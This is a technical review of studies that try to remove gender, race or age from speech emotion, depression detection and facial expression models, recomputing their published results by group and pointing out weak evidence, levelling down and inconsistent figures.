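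The tally is only weak evidence of a pattern. In activation, all five comparisons that were not ties went against women, but five coin tosses would all land the same way once in 16 tries. The evidence is even weaker than that suggests, because two of the five comparisons use the same IEMOCAP speakers and another two use the same MuSE speakers. In valence, the four-to-one split could easily happen by chance.

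Some of the differences may simply come from training a new model. Neural networks trained from different random starting points give somewhat different results, and averaging three runs reduces this variation without showing how large it is. Jaiswal and Mower Provost also used a different rule to choose the settings of the gender-hiding models, including the number of layers, because these models had to predict gender badly as well as emotion well. A baseline model and its counterpart may therefore have differed in size. Training the baseline model several times would have shown how much the difference between men and women varies when nobody tries to hide gender.

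Chapter 8 of Jaiswal's later dissertation reprints the experiment, and the scores for men and for women are unchanged in all sixteen comparisons. A few overall scores differ between the 2019 preprint and the conference paper. For example, the score for predicting valence from sound on MuSE after hiding gender is 0.46 in the preprint but 0.47 in the conference paper and the dissertation.

### The hypothesis came from research on differential privacy

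Jaiswal and Mower Provost expected an uneven effect because of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about whether any particular example was in its training data. Jaiswal and Mower Provost describe the paper as showing that training a model to be invariant to race or gender can harm one group more than others, but it did not examine invariance training.

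Formally, let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let d and d′ be two datasets that differ in one example. M is differentially private if, for every set R of possible results,

P(M(d) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) ∈ R) + δ

When ε and δ are small, training with or without the example gives nearly the same range of results, so someone who inspects the model can learn little about whether the example was used.

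The usual way to achieve this changes each training step in two ways. The first is clipping. The procedure computes a gradient g for each example separately and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C:

clipped gradient = g · min(1, C / length of g)

The procedure then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. Clipping limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

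Together, clipping and noise can make it harder for a model to learn from rare groups. The model soon learns the common kinds of example, and their gradients become small. It keeps making mistakes on the rare kinds, so their gradients are larger and clipping shrinks them more. Because there are few rare examples, their clipped gradients add up to little, and the noise can mask them.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500, while the other digits kept about 6,000 each. A batch of 256 images therefore contained two or three 8s. Without clipping or noise, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With clipping alone or noise alone, it recognised 93% of 8s. With both, it recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. After 60 passes through the data, the average gradient for 8s was still 110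 units long, compared with 11 for the common digits and a clipping limit of 1.

Similar effects appeared in data about people. A classifier trained to recognise gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned ones. A model that classified tweets as positive or negative lost more accuracy on African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples. But rarity was not the only factor. In a set of nature photographs, reptiles were fairly rare, yet the private model still recognised them well.

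None of this applies directly to hiding gender with gradient reversal, which does not require clipping or noise. Differentially private training does not use the gender label and is not designed to remove gender from the representation, so a differentially private emotion model could still reveal every speaker's gender.

Jaiswal and Mower Provost trained another classifier to tell from the representations whether a speaker had been in the training data. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.59 and 0.76 on the baseline models and between 0.55 and 0.71 on the models trained to hide gender. The scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.62 only when the models were trained to hide the speaker's identity. They don't report separate emotion scores for men and women in that test.

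Under differential privacy, the groups that a model already served worst tended to lose the most. In Jaiswal and Mower Provost's experiment, by contrast, the gender that had been ahead at baseline fared worse in eight of the ten comparisons where the genders fared differently. Chance could produce this result, because part of any baseline lead comes from luck in training and tends to disappear when a new model is trained.

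Being in the minority did not predict who lost more either. Women were fewer than a third of the speakers in MuSE, but they fared worse in only two of the six comparisons there. Men fared worse in two, and the other two were ties. The largest loss for women was on MSP-Improv, which has equal numbers of men and women.

Research on differential privacy also compares how much accuracy each group loses. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses Esipova and colleagues' version of this comparison, which averages the private model's accuracy over the randomness in its training. For the handwritten digits, 8s lost 20 percentage points and 2s lost 1, a difference of 19 points. The difference for activation on MSP-Improv was 4 points. Repeating gradient reversal many times and reporting the spread of results would show how much of those 4 points was due to chance in training.

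## Later tests in speech emotion and depression detection

### An early adversarial test

In 2019, the year Jaiswal and Mower Provost posted their experiment, Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues also tried adversarial training in *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition*. They wanted an emotion model that was equally accurate for men and women, not one that protected privacy. Their models predicted activation on MSP-Podcast, where women supplied 18% of the training utterances and 67% of the test set.

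They scored the predictions with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement with the raters and 0 for none:

CCC = 2ρσ_yσ_ŷ / (σ_y² + σ_ŷ² + (μ_y − μ_ŷ)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between labels y and predictions ŷ, and σ and μ are their standard deviations and averages. The score is lower if the predictions are too high overall or too bunched together, even if they rise and fall with the labels.

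The opposing gender classifier in this study received only the model's final prediction and the true label, reduced to "low" or "high" activation. Training penalised the model when the prediction revealed more about gender than the label did. This applies class-conditional invariance to a single output number rather than to the representation, which could still contain information about gender. The researchers also tried a simpler method that replaced the opposing classifier with a penalty for any difference between men's and women's recall on low and high activation.

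| Method | Overall CCC | Women's CCC minus men's | Women's recall minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.684 | −0.234 | −0.067 |
| Adversarial | 0.518 | +0.072 | +0.038 |
| Recall penalty | 0.661 | −0.171 | −0.016 |

The adversarial model nearly closed the gap, but the overall score fell by a quarter. Gorrostieta and colleagues do not give separate scores for men and women, but we can estimate them roughly by treating the overall CCC as an average of the two groups' scores, weighted by their share of the test set. On that assumption, men would have fallen from about 0.84 to 0.47 and women from 0.61 to 0.54. The recall penalty would have left women's score unchanged and lowered men's by about 0.07, which would be levelling down. CCC does not average exactly like this, so the estimates show only the likely direction of the changes.

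The recall column also has a weakness, because it adds the signed differences for low and high activation. If a model labels women "low" too often, their recall rises for low activation and falls for high activation, so the two differences can cancel out.

Adversarial training was also unstable. Across ten training runs from random starting points, the adversarial models' validation scores varied widely, while the recall-penalty models' scores stayed close together. The test results come from one selected model per method.

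The large baseline gap is surprising because women scored 0.01 higher than men for activation in the 2020 experiment, which used the same collection of podcasts. The two studies used different measures and different versions of the data. Jaiswal and Mower Provost also rescaled the sound measurements speaker by speaker, whereas Gorrostieta and colleagues rescaled everyone's by the same amounts. Gorrostieta's team suspects that the shortage of women in the training data caused the gap, and that their sound features suit lower voices better.

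### Thirteen methods compared

In *EMO-Debias*, the largest comparison so far, Lin and colleagues used a later version of MSP-Podcast, with 3,513 speakers and eight emotions, and CREMA-D, with 91 actors and six emotions.

A recording in this study can be labeled with several emotions. The label lists the share of raters who chose each emotion, and an emotion counts as present if its share exceeds one divided by the number of emotions. With eight emotions, the threshold is 12.5%, so a recording that 60% of raters called angry and 20% called disgusted counts as both.

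The researchers skewed the training data so that one gender supplied about 20 times as many examples of each emotion as the other. In one split of CREMA-D, the training set had 240 angry recordings of men and 12 of women, but 58 sad recordings of women and 2 of men. They did not change the test sets. Compared with balanced training data, the skew raised the baseline's true-positive gap from 0.08 to 0.19 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.10 to 0.28 on CREMA-D.

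Hiding gender should help here, because a male voice predicts anger in the training data but not in the test data. The table shows the results for WavLM features. "Overall F1" is the average over emotions, and smaller gaps are better.

| Dataset | Method | Overall F1 | True-positive gap | False-positive gap | F1 gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | Baseline | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
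| MSP-Podcast | Adversarial | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MSP-Podcast | Reweighting | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MSP-Podcast | Downsampling | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| CREMA-D | Baseline | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CREMA-D | Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| CREMA-D | Reweighting | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| CREMA-D | Downsampling | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

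Adversarial training shrank the parity gap but more than doubled the true-positive gap on both datasets. Results were almost the same with three opposing gender classifiers and with a different speech model, XLSR. With XLSR, the true-positive gap rose from 0.18 to 0.53 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.25 to 0.68 on CREMA-D.

Lin and colleagues point out that adversarial training had worked in earlier studies where each recording had a single emotion. They suggest that emotions occurring together cause the problem, because forcing gender out of the representation may disturb the subtle relations among them. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the study has no single-emotion version of the experiment. The study also kept only recordings in which one emotion had won more than half the votes, so the mixtures were fairly mild.

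Another possible explanation is the skew in the training data. When men supply 20 of every 21 angry examples, a representation that reveals anger almost reveals gender too, so the encoder can keep the adversary from predicting gender only by weakening or distorting the information about emotion. Adversarial training on the balanced data would help distinguish the two explanations, but the study reports adversarial training only at the 1:20 skew.

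### An F1 gap larger than the F1 score

The adversarial results on CREMA-D include an F1 gap of 0.66 beside an overall F1 of 0.64. To see why this is odd, write F1 for one emotion as

F1 = 2 · correct detections / (predicted cases + true cases)

The numerator and denominator of the pooled F1 for an emotion are each sums over men and women, so the pooled F1 is a weighted average of the men's and women's scores. If both genders had equal weight and the gap were the same for every emotion, a pooled F1 of 0.64 and a gap of 0.66 would mean that one gender scored 0.97 and the other 0.31. Under the same assumptions, the baseline's scores would be about 0.71 and 0.59.

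It seems implausible that hiding gender raised one group to almost perfect recognition, since human raters disagree about these recordings. The gap may have been extreme for a few rare emotions, or the calculation may contain an error. Lin and colleagues publish no scores by gender, so readers cannot check either explanation or tell which gender's recognition got worse.

The result is also harder to judge because the paper describes WavLM as frozen, meaning that training leaves it unchanged, but then states that adversarial training updates it. The paper reports no probe either, so it is unknown how much gender information remained.

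### Changing the data instead of the representation

Lin and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that crudely removing an attribute from speech often also worsens performance on the task. Several alternatives change the training data instead of the representation.

Reweighting is the simplest. Each training example counts for more if its gender is rare. Lin, Chou and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*, set the weight of an example to

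weight = (examples of the emotion) / (examples of the emotion from that gender)

With 240 angry men and 12 angry women, a man's recording has a weight of 252/240 = 1.05 and a woman's has 252/12 = 21. The two genders then contribute equally to what the model learns about anger, so a male voice is no longer a useful sign of it, even though no step in the procedure removes gender from the representation.

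In *EMO-Debias*, reweighting lowered all four gaps on both datasets. It did so with no visible loss in performance on CREMA-D, but on MSP-Podcast overall F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.37, a larger loss than the adversarial model's. Reweighting also cannot add variety that the data lack. It reduced the true-positive gap on MSP-Podcast to 0.08, the same level as with balanced data, but on CREMA-D, where some emotions had only a handful of recordings from one gender, the gap remained at 0.17, compared with 0.10 for balanced data. Downsampling, which discards examples until the genders are equal, narrowed the CREMA-D gap more than reweighting did but lost more accuracy.

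Reweighting requires each speaker's gender during training. Lin, Chou and Lee also tried it with gender labels predicted by an existing classifier, which was 94% accurate on CREMA-D. The true-positive gap fell from 0.278 to 0.197, compared with 0.171 with the real labels, and overall F1 barely changed. Grouping the voices into 16 clusters, without any gender information, reduced the gap to 0.237.

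Random guessing gave smaller gaps than any trained model, 0.06 for true positives and 0.015 for parity, with an F1 of 0.36.

In *CO-VADA*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) added recordings with converted voices to the training data. They briefly trained a preliminary model and, for each emotion, separated the recordings that were easy for it to classify from those that were hard. They reasoned that the easy ones were likely to fit the dominant pattern, such as angry men. Voice-conversion software then made a copy of each easy recording in the voice of a speaker from a hard one, keeping the emotion. On CREMA-D, with the same baseline as in the reweighting study, the true-positive gap fell from 0.278 to 0.233 and F1 stayed at 0.65. Randomly chosen pairs gave a gap of 0.240, so most of the benefit came from the new voices rather than the choice of pairs.

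Neither study reports separate scores for men and women. When the gap narrows and the overall score stays the same, a large drop for the group that had scored higher is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

### Depression and post-traumatic stress

Depression can make speech slower and flatter, and researchers have trained models to detect it using methods much like those for detecting emotion. Adversarial removal appears to work far better in depression detection than it does in *EMO-Debias*, and the published results include separate scores for men and women.

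Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, used E-DAIC, a collection of interviews conducted by an on-screen interviewer. They cut the interviews into segments of about ten seconds and trained three existing speech models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, to classify each segment, with separate versions for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They used gradient reversal to hide gender, raising λ from almost zero to 1 over the first 200 training steps.

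The table gives F1 as a percentage, averaged over people with and without the condition. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. A negative gap means women scored higher, and a positive difference in change means women gained more than men.

| Condition | Model | Men | Women | Men minus women | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | wav2vec 2.0 | 50.84 → 57.45 | 52.73 → 55.63 | −1.89 → 1.82 | −3.71 |
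| Depression | HuBERT | 54.22 → 57.53 | 41.34 → 46.40 | 12.88 → 11.13 | +1.75 |
| Depression | WavLM | 54.52 → 58.13 | 37.92 → 41.13 | 16.60 → 17.00 | −0.40 |
| PTSD | wav2vec 2.0 | 62.25 → 63.85 | 47.91 → 51.35 | 14.34 → 12.50 | +1.84 |
| PTSD | HuBERT | 63.11 → 68.51 | 40.56 → 48.04 | 22.55 → 20.47 | +2.08 |
| PTSD | WavLM | 60.12 → 60.52 | 29.52 → 48.54 | 30.60 → 11.98 | +18.62 |

Scores improved for both genders in all six comparisons. Kim and colleagues also write that removal greatly reduced the gap between the genders in depression detection, but their scores do not support this. The gap fell by less than two points with HuBERT, grew slightly with WavLM, and reversed direction but stayed the same size with wav2vec 2.0. In PTSD detection, the gap shrank with all three models, but only slightly with HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

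WavLM's F1 for detecting PTSD in women rose from 10.8 to 41.9 after removal. The gain was large, but it started from a very poor baseline. An F1 of 10.8 means the model missed nearly all the positive segments or raised many false alarms for each one it found.

Even the improved scores for women are low. Tossing a coin for every segment would give women an average F1 of about 47 for depression and 49 for PTSD, given how common each label is among their test segments. After removal, only the wav2vec 2.0 models scored above chance for women, while all six models scored above chance for men both before and after removal.

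The make-up of the test set probably explains part of this. In the training data, 30% of women's segments came from people labelled as depressed, compared with 74% in the test data. For men, the figures were 18% and 19%. A baseline model that had learned the lower rate for women from the training data would miss many of the depressed women in the test data. Any change in training that made the model predict depression more often could raise the women's score, whether or not the change was related to gender. The study has no control for this, such as hiding a random label instead of gender.

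The test set is also small, with only 56 interviews. Women contributed 429 of its 2,067 segments. If each interview supplied about the same number of segments, roughly a dozen of the interviews were with women.

Some of the published numbers also conflict. As explained above, the pooled F1 for a class must lie between the men's and women's F1 for that class. After removal, HuBERT's pooled F1 for the depressed class is 58.18, but its F1 is 33.68 for men and 48.63 for women. WavLM's pooled F1 is 53.03, but its F1 is 28.43 for men and 40.11 for women. Two of WavLM's PTSD scores have the same problem, one of them at baseline. A single set of predictions cannot produce these figures. They could come from different training runs, averages over several runs, or copying errors, and the paper does not explain them. The other 20 pooled scores are consistent with the scores by gender. The largest headline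 gain, 13.29 points for HuBERT on depression, depends on one of the inconsistent figures, and HuBERT's scores by gender rise by only 3 to 5 points.

Kim and colleagues plotted the representations in two dimensions and did not train a probe either. Those of men and women formed separate clusters before removal and mixed more afterwards, although one cluster remained.

Hiding a speaker's whole identity has helped depression detection too. *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement* (2022) reports that adversarial training against a speaker classifier improved results for every type of audio feature tested. The method was intended to protect patient privacy, and the main scores combine men and women.

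### Which people the models flag as depressed

The effect of preventing a model from using gender as a shortcut is clearer in DAIC-WOZ, the smaller dataset that E-DAIC extends. Its depression labels are based on an eight-question questionnaire. In the 107 training interviews, 39% of the women and 22% of the men were labelled depressed, so a model can gain accuracy by predicting depression more often when the voice is female.

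Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, removed this link by cutting the training data to 14 interviews for each combination of gender and diagnosis. They compared models trained on spectrograms, which show the energy at each pitch over time, with models trained on raw sound waves. Each pair of rows below differs only in how quickly the learning rate fell during training. The arrows go from results with the original data to results with the balanced data.

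| Input | Women, average F1 | Men, average F1 | Women, depressed class | Men, depressed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 0.628 → 0.547 | 0.539 → 0.497 | 0.619 → 0.397 | 0.279 → 0.264 |
| Spectrogram | 0.665 → 0.573 | 0.527 → 0.514 | 0.641 → 0.449 | 0.277 → 0.324 |
| Raw sound, one filter layer | 0.546 → 0.608 | 0.618 → 0.606 | 0.537 → 0.470 | 0.417 → 0.502 |
| Raw sound, one filter layer | 0.526 → 0.613 | 0.659 → 0.660 | 0.547 → 0.418 | 0.471 → 0.555 |
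| Raw sound, two filter layers | 0.627 → 0.600 | 0.614 → 0.635 | 0.582 → 0.419 | 0.387 → 0.507 |
| Raw sound, two filter layers | 0.679 → 0.586 | 0.553 → 0.668 | 0.615 → 0.462 | 0.267 → 0.598 |

The average scores show no clear pattern. They fell for both genders with the spectrogram, rose for women with one filter layer, and fell for women but rose for men with two filter layers. Scores for the depressed class changed much more consistently, falling for women in all six comparisons and rising for men in five. Scores for people without depression fell for men in all six and rose for women in five. These changes would be expected if the balanced models flagged fewer women and more men as depressed. The validation set had only 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed people, so each score is very uncertain.

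In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (December 2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues gave gender to the model and then subtracted its direct influence, in three steps, instead of hiding it. Their study makes it possible to count the people involved.

1. A small model learns to predict depression from gender alone, while a larger one learns from the voice and gender together. Training adds their outputs, so the small model can absorb whatever gender predicts by itself.
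2. A learned constant stands in for the larger model's output when it has no information about the person. Combining it with the small model's output gives the prediction that gender alone would produce.
3. For a new person, the system computes the full prediction and subtracts the gender-only prediction.

The system requires each person's gender at the time of use, which makes it unsuitable for protecting privacy. Hu and colleagues compared it with sub-sampling to balance the data, the method Bailey and Plumbley had used, and with data augmentation, which creates artificial examples by mixing the features of two people from the same group. They mentioned adversarial training as an often unstable alternative but did not test it.

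The study used two models, called STA and NetVLAD after their main components. It tested them on 47 interviews, 24 with women and 23 with men, including seven depressed people of each gender. The paper reports F1, accuracy and the ratio of depression predictions for women to those for men. The last four columns of the table are counts calculated from those scores, and the counts reproduce the scores exactly.

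| Model | Method | Men's F1 | Women's F1 | Depressed men found | Depressed women found | Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA | Baseline | 0.582 | 0.644 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 16 | 6 of 17 |
| STA | Sub-sampling | 0.589 | 0.597 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| STA | Augmentation | 0.589 | 0.681 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 16 | 5 of 17 |
| STA | Counterfactual | 0.654 | 0.631 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 17 |
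| NetVLAD | Baseline | 0.775 | 0.772 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| NetVLAD | Sub-sampling | 0.753 | 0.698 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 17 |
| NetVLAD | Augmentation | 0.795 | 0.772 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| NetVLAD | Counterfactual | 0.808 | 0.798 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 16 | 2 of 17 |

The counterfactual method raised F1 for men in both models. For women, F1 fell by 0.013 in one model and rose by 0.026 in the other. In both models, the method detected two more men with depression but raised two more false alarms among men. It raised fewer false alarms among women, but detected two fewer women with depression with STA and one fewer with NetVLAD. The method therefore worked less well for women with depression and better for women without it, a difference that an average over all women doesn't show. Which error matters more depends on what happens to people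 whom the model flags or misses.

The method also appears to overcorrect. The STA baseline predicted depression 2.6 times as often for women as for men. After the correction the ratio was 0.72, although the two groups had almost the same rate of depression in the test set.

All these differences involve very few people. The counterfactual method raised overall accuracy from 0.681 to 0.702 with STA and from 0.809 to 0.830 with NetVLAD, which in each case is one more correctly classified interview.

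### The lack of evidence from systems in use

None of these experiments tested a system in everyday use. No published study appears to have measured how hiding gender changes the accuracy of a deployed emotion or depression detector for men and for women.

Gorrostieta and colleagues worked at Cogito and had call centres in mind. They reduced their recordings to an 8 kHz sampling rate, but the recordings were podcasts. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) includes results from an in-house test set, though it does not describe the recordings as coming from a product. On that set, its model scored 28.6% for women and 44.8% for men on a variant of unweighted average recall (UAR). On a public test set, the scores were 45.8% and 50.4%. The paper gives the larger number of men in the training data as a likely reason for the gap. It did not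 test any method of hiding gender, so it shows only that a baseline gap can be much larger on one set of recordings than on another.

### Penalising the gap in speech language models

Emotion recognition research has begun to use speech language models, which take a recording and written instructions and answer in words. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured gender gaps in five such models in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, then trained one of them, Qwen2-Audio, to reduce its gap. They used MELD-ST, a dataset of acted dialogue in English, Japanese and German that covers seven emotions.

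Before any further training, the gender gap depended on the language and on whether the model also received a transcript. A transcript improved recognition in four of the five models, but it widened the average gap in two of them. Ultravox had the smallest gap for speech alone but was also the worst at recognising emotion.

Their training method makes no attempt to remove gender from the representation. For each language, it computes the model's average loss on women and on men. It takes the language with the largest difference and adds the square of that difference to the training objective:

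E = L(emotion) + λ · (largest gap in loss)²

The weight λ starts at zero, so the model first learns the task. At each check on held-out data, λ rises if the gap exceeds 0.02 and falls if it is smaller, staying between 0 and 10.

A penalty of this kind can reward levelling down directly. Take a single language with equal numbers of men and women, and suppose that the model's loss is higher for women. The objective is then

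E = ½L(women) + ½L(men) + λ(L(women) − L(men))²

A small increase in the men's loss changes E by ½ − 2λ(L(women) − L(men)) per unit of increase. With λ = 10 and a gap of 0.1, this equals −1.5, so making the model worse for men improves the objective. The penalty also pushes the women's loss down, and which effect is larger depends on how much the model can still learn about women's speech.

The table compares the method with ordinary further training on the same data. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and F1 is weighted by how common each emotion is.

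| Input | Training | F1 | F1 gap | Accuracy gap | True-positive gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Ordinary | 47.50 | 2.87 | 3.08 | 11.28 | 2.64 |
| Speech | Gap penalty | 51.38 | 3.52 | 4.44 | 6.38 | 3.01 |
| Speech and transcript | Ordinary | 56.13 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 9.50 | 2.03 |
| Speech and transcript | Gap penalty | 57.68 | 1.84 | 2.53 | 7.08 | 2.69 |

Recognition improved and the true-positive gap narrowed, but the other three gaps widened in both settings. In their summary, Pang and colleagues report a reduction in bias based on comparing their model with another company's. Relative to ordinary training, the average of the four gaps fell from 4.97 to 4.34 for speech alone but rose from 3.42 to 3.53 with transcripts. Even with the penalty, the F1 gap for German speech without a transcript was large, at 7.47 points, up from 4.50 before any further training.

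These results come from one random starting point, so part of the difference may be chance. The published scores for speech alone are also identical in every column whether or not the training squares the gap, which is unlikely for two separately trained models.

Lin and colleagues had included a similar penalty on differences in true-positive and false-positive rates in *EMO-Debias*. The penalty had little effect with WavLM, lowering the true-positive gap from 0.19 to 0.17 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.28 to 0.27 on CREMA-D.

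Stronger penalties narrow the gap. When Pang and colleagues fixed λ at 10 from the start, the average gap for speech alone halved, from 4.97 to 2.47 points, but F1 fell from 47.5 to 29.7, below the 34.9 that Qwen2-Audio had scored before any further training. They do not publish separate scores for men and women, but both groups' scores must have fallen sharply, because the F1 gap was only about two points after overall F1 fell by almost eighteen.

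## Tests on facial expressions and other images

Most of the speech studies compared only men and women. RAF-DB, a collection of face photographs from the internet, has labels for gender, race and age, so Xu and colleagues could report separate scores for 16 groups, including combinations such as Asian women. Hiding all three attributes lowered almost every group's score in one version of their experiment and raised most groups' scores in another.

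### Three models of facial expression

Xu and colleagues trained models to recognise seven expressions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. They used 11,512 photographs for training and 2,876 for testing. In the test set, 77% of the faces were labelled Caucasian, 16% Asian and 7% African-American. More than half belonged to people aged 20 to 39, and only 3% to people aged 70 or over.

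All the models used ResNet-18, a standard image network that turns each photograph into a representation of 512 numbers. The baseline model was trained only to recognize expressions. An "attribute-aware" model also received the person's age, gender and race as inputs, and a "disentangled" model was trained to keep all three out of its representation.

The disentangled model used a confusion loss instead of gradient reversal. Gradient reversal rewards the encoder when the attribute classifier is wrong, whereas a confusion loss rewards it when the classifier is undecided. For gender, the loss is

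L(confusion) = −½ log p(man) − ½ log p(woman)

where the two p's are the probabilities that the classifier gives. The loss is smallest when both equal ½. For the three race labels the target is ⅓ each, and for the five age groups it is ⅕ each. The whole objective is

E = L(expression) + L(attributes) + α · L(confusion)

where α sets the weight of the confusion loss. L(attributes) is the attribute classifiers' own prediction error. Without it, they could learn to answer "equally likely" for every face while the representation still contained the information.

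The researchers trained each model with and without data augmentation, which meant randomly cropping, tilting and mirroring the training photographs and adjusting their contrast.

### Scores for sixteen groups

The table compares the baseline with the disentangled model. Scores are unweighted average recall (UAR) in percent, and guessing would score 14. The changes are calculated from the published scores.

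| Group | Without augmentation | Change | With augmentation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 65.3 → 62.5 | −2.8 | 72.3 → 74.2 | +1.9 |
| Women | 63.5 → 61.0 | −2.5 | 74.1 → 74.4 | +0.3 |
| Caucasian | 65.9 → 63.4 | −2.5 | 74.7 → 75.6 | +0.9 |
| African-American | 68.1 → 58.4 | −9.7 | 76.3 → 76.6 | +0.3 |
| Asian | 60.0 → 54.4 | −5.6 | 67.8 → 70.4 | +2.6 |
| Ages 0–3 | 63.6 → 56.7 | −6.9 | 80.2 → 65.0 | −15.2 |
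| Ages 4–19 | 59.5 → 57.0 | −2.5 | 61.1 → 69.9 | +8.8 |
| Ages 20–39 | 65.9 → 62.9 | −3.0 | 74.9 → 76.4 | +1.5 |
| Ages 40–69 | 65.0 → 60.1 | −4.9 | 73.8 → 72.1 | −1.7 |
| Ages 70+ | 51.3 → 51.6 | +0.3 | 60.8 → 62.2 | +1.4 |
| Caucasian men | 65.3 → 63.6 | −1.7 | 73.3 → 74.5 | +1.2 |
| African-American men | 77.0 → 63.2 | −13.8 | 66.4 → 78.7 | +12.3 |
| Asian men | 61.2 → 56.2 | −5.0 | 67.8 → 70.2 | +2.4 |
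| Caucasian women | 64.1 → 62.2 | −1.9 | 74.7 → 75.5 | +0.8 |
| African-American women | 61.6 → 62.8 | +1.2 | 87.6 → 74.6 | −13.0 |
| Asian women | 59.1 → 52.4 | −6.7 | 65.6 → 69.0 | +3.4 |

Without augmentation, 14 of the 16 groups lost accuracy. Yet the fairness ratio, the lowest group score divided by the highest, rose from 0.78 to 0.82 for age, because the oldest group's score hardly changed while the other four age groups' scores fell towards it. For combinations of gender and race, the ratio rose from 0.77 to 0.83, even though Asian women, who already had the lowest score, lost 6.7 points. The ratio fell only for race, from 0.88 to 0.86.

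With augmentation, scores rose for 13 groups and fell for three. The ratio rose for gender, race, age and the combinations of gender and race, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the disentangled model was the fairest of the three, which it was by their measure. But much of the rise in the age ratio, from 0.76 to 0.81, came from a 15-point drop in the score for children aged 0 to 3, the highest-scoring group under the baseline. If their score had stayed at 80.2, the ratio would have reached only 0.78.

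Augmentation raised the overall score for African-American faces by 0.3 points, but this average combines a 12-point rise for men with a 13-point fall for women.

These large swings may be due to the small number of photographs. The test set has 158 images of children aged 0 to 3, of which two show anger, three fear and three disgust. UAR weights every expression equally, so misreading one more angry child lowers it by 7.1 points, and misreading one more frightened or disgusted child lowers it by 4.8. Three such mistakes could explain the whole drop. Xu and colleagues warn that the results for the youngest, the oldest and African-American people are probably unstable.

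Giving the model the sensitive attributes also had uneven effects. With augmentation, the attribute-aware model scored 54.3 for people aged 70 or over, compared with 60.8 for the baseline, and the age ratio fell to 0.72.

Augmentation alone did more for accuracy than either treatment. It raised the baseline's score for both genders, all three races and all five age groups, by between 1.6 and 16.6 points. The age ratio still fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76, because the youngest group gained more than the oldest. On this dataset, the age ratio had improved when accuracy fell for nearly every group.

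Xu and colleagues do not explain why hiding the attributes hurt most groups without augmentation but helped most groups with it. They report one score per model, so random variation in training may have contributed. The gains also depend on giving rare and common expressions equal weight. With augmentation, the disentangled model recognised anger more often than the baseline did (81.0% against 73.8%) but neutral faces less often (82.1% against 87.6%), and neutral faces were four times as common as angry ones.

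The researchers repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with smile detection as the task. Without augmentation, all eight groups by gender and age lost between 0.1 and 0.3 points. With augmentation, changes ranged from −0.1 to +0.6 points, and older men, the worst-served group, gained most. Xu and colleagues attribute these small effects to the larger dataset and the easier task, on which the baseline was already about 93% accurate.

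### A later model and a misleading comparison

*Balancing the Scales* (Rizvi, Seth and Narang, 2024) reports higher scores than Xu and colleagues for most groups on the same two datasets. Its encoder is trained to prevent an opposing classifier from predicting the person's gender, race or age. A third network reconstructs the photograph from the representation, which discourages the encoder from discarding details of the expression. A separate classifier learns to recognise expressions only after this training.

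The comparison with Xu and colleagues can't show what effect hiding the attributes had. The new system uses a different architecture and a different split of the data, and the earlier scores for age groups and for combinations of gender and race come from several models. The score for children aged 0 to 3 comes from the baseline with augmentation, the one for ages 4 to 19 from the disentangled model, and the one for African-American men from the attribute-aware model.

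Rizvi and colleagues ran a closer test, training their system with and without the opposing classifier. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 76.1% with it and 76.0% without. But the fairness ratio was higher with it, at 0.999 against 0.914 for gender and 0.94 against 0.79 for race. They publish no scores by group for this test, so the effect on each gender can only be roughly estimated. If the average lies midway between the two genders, the ratio of 0.914 without the classifier implies scores of about 79% and 73%. Adding the classifier would then have lowered accuracy by roughly three points for the better-served gender and raised it by about as much for the other.

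The published race figures are also inconsistent. Scores for the three races range from 75.5 for Asian faces to 77.1 for African-American faces, which gives a ratio of 0.98, but the published ratio is 0.94. A score of 72.6 for Asian faces would match the published ratio and fall between the scores for Asian men (73.4) and Asian women (71.7).

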